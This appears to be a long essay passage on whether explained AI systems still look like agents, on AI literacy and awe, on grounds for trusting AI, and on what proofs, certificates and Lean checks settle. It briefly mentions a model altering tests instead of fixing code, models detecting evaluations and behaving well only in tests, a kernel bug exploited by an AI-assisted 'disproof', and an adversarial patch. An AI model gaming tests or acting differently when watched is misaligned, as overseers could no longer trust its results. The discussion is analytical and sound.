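They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In a mechanical rule, the next move depends only on the last move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, which allows about 280 trillion rules. In a goal description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some proportion of mistakes. Each score below is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so lower is better.

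| What the triangle did | Score for mechanical rules | Score for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in a circle | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took a slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct route, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of roughly 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The random walk shows a weakness of the method, which classifies it as a device with 92% probability even though neither description fits it well. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have scored 138.6, which is better than both.

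The triangle that turns at walls is a simple example of explaining away. Someone watching it might think it wants to avoid walls, but the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its moves much better. Orseau and colleagues write that once the observer has this rule, the triangle "seems to lose its agency aspect".

Their opposite example is the part of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, that picks a move without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is only a few words. A thermostat falls in between, because "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting".

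Describing a system by its goal can take fewer bits than listing its moves. Suppose a robot in a maze of 32 by 32 squares starts from 100 different squares and reaches the same goal square in 20 moves each time. Each move is up, down, left or right, which takes two bits to record, so a list of all the routes takes 100 × 20 × 2 = 4,000 bits. Naming the goal takes only 10 bits, because there are 1,024 squares. The goal description also needs a planner, a fixed program that finds the shortest route on a map of the maze and has a rule for ties. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the goal description takes 1,010 bits, about a quarter of the length of the list. A list of 25 routes would take only 1,000 bits, so the goal description is shorter only when there are at least 26 routes.

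If someone then bricks up a corridor, the planner can compute the new routes from the new map, while the old list is useless. This is the best reason to describe the robot by its goal, but a list of routes is a weak alternative to compare it with. In an empty room, "go sideways until you are level with the square, then go up or down" would predict every route in very few bits, and whether to call that a rule or a goal would be a matter of taste. The goal description is clearly better only when there are so many obstacles that no simple rule predicts the routes.

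Orseau and colleagues also acknowledge a difficulty in deciding how to count the planner's computing time. If the comparison ignores computing time, a mechanical description can include the planner too, so a goal description can be shorter by at most the planner's length. If the comparison penalizes slow programs but not the planning in goal descriptions, almost everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggest penalizing goals more heavily to compensate, but the theory doesn't determine how much.

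Whether AlphaZero still looks like an agent depends on whether we count the computing time needed to use a description. If we ignore that time, its training recipe counts as a short mechanical description of the finished network. But nobody could use the recipe to predict a move during a game, so for people with limited time, the goal of winning remains the better description, even though engineers know exactly how the network was produced.

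### Useful or true?

Critics object that a description can be short and useful without being true. Dennett described two opposing views of belief in his 1981 essay. Realists think that whether someone has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a certain virus. On the opposing view, it is more like whether they have style or talent.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. The philosopher Peter Smith replied that centres of gravity are only useful fictions. The Earth and the Moon don't really pull on each other as if each were a single point, although that approximation is good enough for many calculations. Jerry Fodor thought a pattern in behaviour was not enough, and that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them.

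Dennett answers that people who predict others' behavior from their beliefs and desires do far better than chance and could get rich by betting on their predictions. Astrologers also think they see patterns in human affairs, but they have made money only by selling those patterns to other people. This is a good reply to the view that goals exist only in the observer's mind.

Dennett accepts that there may not always be a single right answer about what the goals are. He imagines two people who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but one expects her to kill herself and the other doesn't. In his view, there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs she really had, even after one prediction has proved right.

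The same could happen with a machine. Suppose the square that the robot always reaches has a battery charger on it. "It wants to reach that square" and "it wants to reach the charger" predict the same routes, however many anyone records, unless someone moves the charger. Two accounts of an AI system's goals might likewise make the same predictions for every ordinary task and different ones for an emergency that nobody has tested.

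If engineers found a part of the robot's network that tracked the charger, and could send the robot somewhere else by changing that part, even someone with Fodor's standards would have a reason to say that the robot was pursuing the charger. Interpretability research, which some people expect to show that there is "nothing there", could therefore strengthen the case that a system has a goal by explaining its mechanism better.

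### Who finds AI magical

Whether people feel awe at an AI system is a separate question from whether a description of its goals is accurate, and answering it requires evidence about people. In one study from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel gave a 25-question multiple-choice test about AI to 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, then asked them to rate statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of how magical AI seemed were 0.09 points lower for each additional correct answer, or almost a full point lower for ten.

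Another study of 1,000 people used a 17-question test and also asked about awe, with statements about gasps, goosebumps and dropping jaws. The table gives the average change in each seven-point rating per additional correct answer.

| Rating | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 |
| AI is capable of tasks such as driving a car or composing a song | +0.07 |

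People who knew less about AI were in awe of it even though they thought it was less capable than better-informed people did. If awe were simply a response to ability, they would have thought it was more capable.

The links are modest. Based on the reported statistics, knowledge accounts for about 11% of the variation in how magical AI seemed in the first study, and for between 4% and 5% of the variation in how magical it seemed and in how much awe people felt in the second. Other factors must explain most of the differences between people.

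Tully and colleagues mainly studied who wants to use AI, and found that people who know less about it were generally keener. Most of the people they asked expected the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at the customers who know the most about AI. People with less knowledge were more willing to let AI do tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, but less willing to let it do related tasks that don't, such as checking the column's facts. This exception fits the idea that a sense of magic is part of AI's appeal to them.

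Their explanation is close to Weizenbaum's. If a program predicts which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows nothing about AI may think it has a sense of humour and be amazed, while someone who knows about pattern matching can see how it might make these predictions without one.

But the researchers only measured what people already knew about AI and didn't teach them anything. Finding AI magical might make people less inclined to study it, or something else might affect both how much they know and how magical they find it. In another of the studies, people who knew more about AI also tended to know much more about history, biology, geography and literature. The tests also covered matters such as regulation and where companies use algorithms, so even a perfect score is far from showing that someone understands how a network produces its answers. Tully and colleagues call for research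 into whether teaching people about AI changes their attitudes.

In experiments reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people were more likely to attribute a mind to a gadget if its description made it sound unpredictable. If that also holds for language models, a theorem showing that a model must get a certain share of obscure birthdays wrong might do little to make the model seem less like a mind, because it doesn't help users predict the model's next answer. An explanation that let users foresee particular mistakes could do more.

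### Those who know more and expect more

The people who build AI seem to expect more of it than the public does, which suggests that knowing more about AI does not make it seem ordinary. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about where it was heading. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a similar divide between most people, who find AI only modestly useful, and many of those who build it or use it obsessively, who worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity.

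People who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and those who work there have a professional and financial interest in its success. Staff who chose to respond may also have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't. So the gap of 52 percentage points can't measure how knowledge affects expectations. Anthropic's staff also don't have a full explanation of their models, so the survey can't show how people would react to one.

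Insiders' high expectations of AI count against the idea that anyone who knows a network is "just" matrix multiplication will stop taking it seriously. They are also consistent with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know more about AI consider it more capable. Expecting a Nobel-level discovery from AI is a judgment about its ability, and a person can make that judgment without feeling awe or seeing AI as magical.

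Many worries about AI have little to do with whether it seems like an agent. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for their thinking. Power looms put weavers out of work without anyone having to believe that looms had goals. Similarly, a perfect explanation of language models could leave both fears as reasonable as before.

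### Awe, agency and performance

Explanation plausibly reduces awe, but only an experiment that randomly assigns people to different lessons can show by how much. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who have never studied AI and have them all use the same chatbot on the same difficult tasks. Half would then take a course on how the chatbot produces its answers, and the other half an equally long course on the history of computing, because awe may fade with time and attention whatever people learn. The researchers would test whether the first group had become better at predicting the chatbot's mistakes. Everyone would then rate their awe of the chatbot, its abilities and the goals they attribute to it, once straight after the course and again six months later. With 500 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just under a fifth of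 a standard deviation.

Researchers should run the same experiment with ELIZA. If lessons on how the programs work reduced people's awe of ELIZA but not of the chatbot, Weizenbaum's maxim would apply mainly to programs that do less than they seem to. If the lessons reduced awe of both, even among people who still thought the chatbot highly capable, the maxim would hold for awe in general. Since nobody can yet teach a full explanation of a large language model, the experiment would test only the effect of the best partial one.

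Whether an explained system still looks like an agent depends on whether a mechanical account predicts its behaviour as well as its supposed goals do, about as briefly and quickly, including when circumstances change. The work on hallucination provides such an account for one kind of behaviour. If DeepSeek-V3 gives a user a false birthday because it fills gaps in its data with plausible dates, it should do the same for any obscure person, even when nobody could gain from a false answer. Supposing that the model is lying to the user would not improve this prediction.

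No theorem offers a similar replacement when a model repairs a faulty program by making a change, running the tests and making a different change if they fail. From the description "It is trying to get the tests to pass", an observer can predict that the model will continue after a failure and anticipate that it might alter the tests instead of the program. The observer could not work out either from a list of weights in any reasonable time.

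A chatbot's apparent goals also change from one request to the next. The method of Orseau and colleagues can allow for a change of goal, as it did with the triangle that headed for one balloon and then another, but every change makes the goal description longer. A chatbot may therefore count as an agent during a long task without having any goal that lasts across conversations. General limits on what networks can learn or compute won't show whether a particular system has lasting goals.

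Performance is the simplest of the three, because an explanation can change people's estimate of it but not the performance itself. Anyone who reads ELIZA's templates should think less of its command of English, because they had credited it with something it never did. But a computer-checked proof is still proved even if the way it was produced comes to seem ordinary.

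## What formal results can settle about trust

A mathematician can accept a computer-checked proof without knowing how the system that wrote it works. But most AI output comes without a proof, so people have to decide how much to rely on systems that nobody fully understands.

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. Trust, on many accounts, also involves commitments that someone can break. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, takes from the philosopher Annette Baier the distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. If a climber's rope snaps, a manufacturer who faked the safety tests has betrayed the climber, but the rope itself has not. A theorem about a network can support reliance because it concerns what the network does. It has less to do with whether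 to trust the people who built the network and chose what to prove about it.

### Is a good record enough?

Many people think nobody should trust an AI system without an explanation of how it works. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collects examples, including an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that calls opening up algorithms "a necessary first step". The best argument for this view is that an explanation can expose a bad reason behind good results. Shen mentions a network that used spoons to recognise pictures of chocolate sauce. It would do well in any test where the two appear together, but a researcher who knew about the spoons could predict that it would fail on a picture of a spoon in an empty bowl.

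Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think people can be justified in believing a result without such access. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), they restate Humphreys's idea of opacity in terms of justification, so that a process is opaque to people who can't survey all the steps that justify its result. Those people may still be justified in believing the result because the process consistently gives good results. They call this view computational reliabilism. According to Koskinen, they accept four kinds of evidence: checks that the program calculates correctly and that its results match reality, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán applies the idea to algorithms in general, with all the evidence coming from outside the algorithm.

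The main difficulty is that a system may face conditions that differ from those in which it was tested. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic network makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 test cases. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided its future patients resemble those in the test.

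As Shen notes, early developers of medical networks often tested a model on one hospital's patients and wrongly concluded that it would work at another. For example, the first hospital might use a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the network might have learned to recognise that scanner's images. The 3,000 clean cases would then be very little evidence that the network works in a hospital that scans everyone with the same machine.

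A reliabilist can reply that a good record alone was never supposed to be enough. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also counts stress tests and debate among experts as signs of reliability, and a developer who had tested at only one hospital would fall short of that standard. The reply is fair, but someone still has to think of the right stress test, and the scanner may seem an obvious thing to test only in hindsight.

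*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle disagreements between a doctor and a network about a patient. Computational reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable, but the answer can depend on which cases we compare. In a made-up example, the network is right about 95% of all patients and the doctor about 92%, but for patients over 80 the network is right about 75% and the doctor about 90%. For an 84-year-old with an unusual combination of illnesses, there may be no useful record of how often either is right.

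### Testing without looking inside

Shen goes further than the reliabilists and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run the system at will is both. Shen takes trusting an AI system to mean expecting it to fulfil a particular contract, such as diagnosing 95% of a hospital's patients correctly. This is closer to what Baier calls reliance, and Shen says that an AI system is a tool without moral responsibility.

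Shen describes four levels of access to a system. At level 0, people don't know that it exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it on any task and any data, and at level 3 they can also understand what happens inside. People judge a system by predicting whether it will fulfil its contract, and the testing possible at level 2 is sufficient for that. Many doctors already use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how the machines work.

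Shen thinks that understanding how a system works internally isn't sufficient either, because theoretical arguments about complicated systems often turn out to be wrong. Programmers test even code they have studied carefully. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

The argument that running a system is sufficient is incomplete. Someone who may run it on any data still doesn't have the data it will meet next year, and Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort. The claim that running the system is necessary is also too strong. Shen accepts that knowledge of the inside can be enough for simple systems, and Gross and colleagues proved guarantees about a small network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights.

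A newer problem is that test questions are rarely identical to real requests, and a model that can distinguish them may behave well only in tests. The largest of the Claude models that Kaplan compared was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Testers may have to examine its internal workings to find out whether that affects its behaviour.

Shen accepts that interpretability can save data and help when people can't state exactly what they want from a system. This narrows the disagreement with those who demand explanations mostly to whether explanations are indispensable or just one useful source of evidence.

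### Why an honest explanation can fail

Even people who want explanations may not get them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search through a network of concepts. The explainer knows N concepts, including the one to explain, and the listener already knows K of them. At each step the explainer tries one concept, and the explanation succeeds as soon as the listener recognises one, because the explainer can then build a chain from it to the concept being explained. The model assumes that both people are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly.

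An engineer might have to explain to a doctor why a program combines the votes of many decision trees. Second opinions would be an ideal place to start because doctors know about them, but an engineer who doesn't think of them might start with the mathematics and run out of time.

In the simplest version, every concept connects to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order. The average number of tries is then

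N/(K + 1).

With 300 concepts, the explainer needs about 150 tries on average if one concept is shared, 100 if two are shared, and 27 if 10 are shared. Truong and colleagues write that explanation becomes much quicker once shared knowledge passes a threshold, but their formula has no threshold. The second shared concept reduces the number of tries the most, and each later one reduces it by less.

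Explaining also takes time, and neither person knows in advance how many concepts they share. If they consider every possible number equally likely, the first try has a 1/2 chance of succeeding. The chance for the next try falls to 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two, and 1/11 after nine. If a successful explanation is worth the effort of ten tries, they should give up after nine failures. But if they actually share 30 of the 300 concepts, they would give up without finding a shared one about 38% of the time.

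Truong and colleagues also ran simulations with 300 concepts in which the explainer expected to share about 10. When the explainer was fairly sure of that number, the expected benefit of another try rose at first, because each failure left fewer concepts to search, and later fell. When the explainer was less sure, the expected benefit fell from the start, because each failure also suggested that the two shared fewer concepts than the explainer had expected. Explainers who are surer of how much they share should therefore keep trying for longer.

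The model shows that an explanation can fail even when nobody is dishonest or ignorant, but not that trust is inevitable. The explainer in the model searches blindly and can't ask questions, whereas a real engineer could ask the doctor "Do you ever ask for a second opinion?" or try again the next day. Truong and colleagues argue that their assumptions favour explanation, because real concepts connect to only a few others. Their assumption about connections does favour it, but the ban on asking questions doesn't.

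Their practical warning is more convincing. A language model can produce a clear but false explanation, and a listener who has given up on finding a real one may accept it. They suggest that developers instead build trust through records of reliability in particular fields, much as people trust calculators because they have always been right.

### Who answers for the result

Koskinen objects that a record of reliability can't replace trust between people. In a large research project, nobody can check all the work, so each scientist has to trust colleagues not to invent data or cut corners, and can blame them if they do. Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but someone else understands those instruments and can answer for them. If a network is essentially opaque, there is no such person. Koskinen writes that Durán and Formanek give reasons to rely on the network but don't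 deal with responsibility at all.

One proposed solution is to treat a scientist and a network as a single agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Koskinen replies that some versions of this idea require the scientist to monitor how the instrument works, which is impossible with an opaque network. Versions without this requirement don't provide the kind of trust that research depends on.

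But people can be accountable for something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Its manufacturers could be accountable for its purity, the recommended dose and the honesty of their claims about it. Similarly, an AI developer can be accountable for how it tested a network and for deciding to release it.

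Koskinen's argument is stronger for value judgements. Designing a network to detect tumours involves a balance between missing some tumours and alarming healthy patients. Its developers can measure that balance for men and women, or for old and young patients, and defend it. If training has produced a different balance for a group that nobody thought to check, nobody can defend it, since it wasn't anyone's decision.

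Developers can also miss failures that have nothing to do with values. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful round patch. When someone printed it and put it in a scene, image classifiers classified the image as a toaster, whatever else was in it. Ordinary test photographs would not have revealed this, because none of them contained the patch.

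### What a proof about a network covers

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a network takes two measurements, a and b, and has two neurons. One calculates a + b, the other calculates a − b, and both replace negative results with zero. The network subtracts the second output from the first to get a score, and outputs "safe" if the score is above zero. If both measurements are 2, the neurons output 4 and 0, so the score is 4 and the network outputs "safe".

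Now suppose each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.5, so both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Then a + b is at least 3 and a − b is at most 1, which means the score is at least 2. The answer stays "safe" for every pair of measurements in this range. There are infinitely many such pairs, so no tester could try them all.

This method is quick but too cautious. If each measurement may be wrong by up to d, it guarantees a score of at least 4 − 4d, which is above zero only if d is less than 1. The true limit is 2, because the score stays above zero as long as both measurements do. It is (a + b) − (a − b), or 2b, when a is larger than b, and a + b otherwise. The quick method gives a lower limit because it combines the lowest value of a + b, where a is small, with the highest value of a − b, where a is large, and a can't be both at once.

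The exact answer required considering two cases, depending on whether the second neuron outputs zero. With a hundred neurons, there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about a million trillion trillion. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but they still can't handle large networks, so Ladner and Althoff had to verify GPT-2 one layer at a time.

Even a perfect certificate of this type would not have ruled out the toaster patch, because certificates for image classifiers usually cover only small changes to each pixel, and the patch changes a few pixels a lot. A certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right. A classifier that answers "toaster" to everything would pass, because no change to the input could alter its answer.

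### Rice's theorem and its limits

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to pose a much broader obstacle. He proved that if a property concerns what programs output, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

For example, suppose someone had a perfect method for deciding whether a program ever reveals a certain password. They could use it to find out whether any other program P ever finishes running, by writing a new program that runs P without showing its output and then prints the password. The new program reveals the password exactly when P finishes, so the method would show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program, so the perfect password method can't exist.

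The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof that a particular AI system is safe. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will obviously never reveal the password. A verifier can also return "unknown" when it fails to find a proof, and a cautious company could then refuse to use any program that the verifier hadn't approved. This policy is consistent with the theorem, though it would reject some harmless programs.

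A single pass through a neural network always finishes, and a real network accepts only a finite number of different inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all. The main obstacle to verifying a pass is therefore the number of inputs, not Rice's theorem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, far too many to test. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a model can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes, but developers can limit both.

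Shen mentions undecidability as a reason to run programs rather than just inspect them. But running a program doesn't solve the problem, because a program that hasn't revealed the password after a year might still reveal it tomorrow.

### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose a company proves that its program for sorting lists of numbers always produces output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list has this property too, so the company also needs to prove that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Together, these two properties are what people mean by sorting.

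Nobody knows how to do the same for "gives good medical advice" or "doesn't help criminals". A developer could train a second network to score how harmful an answer is, and prove that the first network's answers always get low scores. But the first network could still give harmful answers if the second network scored them too low.

Shen grades evidence about AI systems from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance and how easily lay people can understand it. Some mathematical proofs get nearly full marks for correctness but only 1 or 2 for the other criteria, while some tests on fresh data get 4 for all three. These grades are rough judgements, but they show why a regulator might prefer a good test to an irrelevant theorem. Rao's theorem about regulation covers only explanations, not tests or proofs of behaviour. Shen thinks developers should keep trying to define what people want in measurable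 terms, even for ethical requirements, instead of falling back on interpretability.

### Trusting a proof but not its author

In mathematics, people can often state exactly what they want. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. The part of Lean that does this checking is called the kernel.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. It has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. When Andrew Wiles presented the first human proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it.

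Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without a researcher directing them. They began with a list of 59 milestones to prove along the way and 47 results from the earlier work. Their proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one. Lean checks both proofs the same way, regardless of how the agents worked.

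Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project. A group is roughly a complete set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. AI agents directed by Axiom's staff turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

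The formalization exposed many small mistakes in the published proof and 34 more noteworthy problems. For the most substantial of these, the project took a different route from the published argument, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Until then, mathematicians had accepted the theorem partly on trust, since hardly anyone could check all 15,000 pages. Opaque AI systems wrote the new proof, yet it made people less dependent on one another's word, the opposite of what Koskinen fears.

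A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

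People would soon notice that mistake, because no proof of the statement could pass the check. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a typo required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem isn't a serious worry. It fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people have checked carefully. The list of simple groups is harder to check because its definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

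The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the agents couldn't have proved it. But the proof could still succeed if a definition was too broad and let in extra groups, since every finite simple group would still be on the list.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its recent results in mathematics. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof can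 still establish its own formal statement, but that wouldn't show that the written argument is correct.

### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is a program too and can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that Lean accepted. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the disproof exploited a mistake in the kernel. It also passed a slightly outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated mistake. The developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

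The developers' longer-term solution was to prove that a checker works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude models wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that it can't accept contradictory mathematics. The official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

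Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

Anyone who accepts such a proof still relies on a few programs, on the axioms and on whoever ran the check, but this is far less demanding than having to understand the model that wrote the proof. When Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's proof on his own computer, the computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

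A checked proof also may not teach anyone anything. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard as saying that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true, and few will learn why from a proof that runs to 13 million lines of code.

### What each kind of result settles

A checked proof supports one output, while a verified property describes a system's behaviour over a range of inputs. The bounds on learning, computing and explanation apply to whole classes of systems, but they provide less information about any particular answer.

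| Kind of result | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning bound | Kalai and colleagues' bound on hallucination | The lowest error rate a calibrated base model can have on facts that its training data barely cover | Which answers are wrong, and how much later training or a search tool would help |
| Computing limit | The limit on what a transformer can do in one pass | That some tasks are out of reach for immediate answers once the input is long enough, if a widely believed conjecture holds | What a particular model can do, especially if it writes out its reasoning |
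| Explanation-length bound | Suzuki and Wang's inequality | How short a completely faithful explanation can be, on average | Whether a shorter, approximate explanation would be good enough for a given purpose |
| Verified property | A certificate that small errors in the input don't change the answer | That the property holds for every input in the stated range | Whether the answer is right, and what happens outside that range |
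| Checked output | The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | That the formal statement follows from the axioms, if the checker works | Whether it is the intended statement, and whether the same system's unchecked answers are right |
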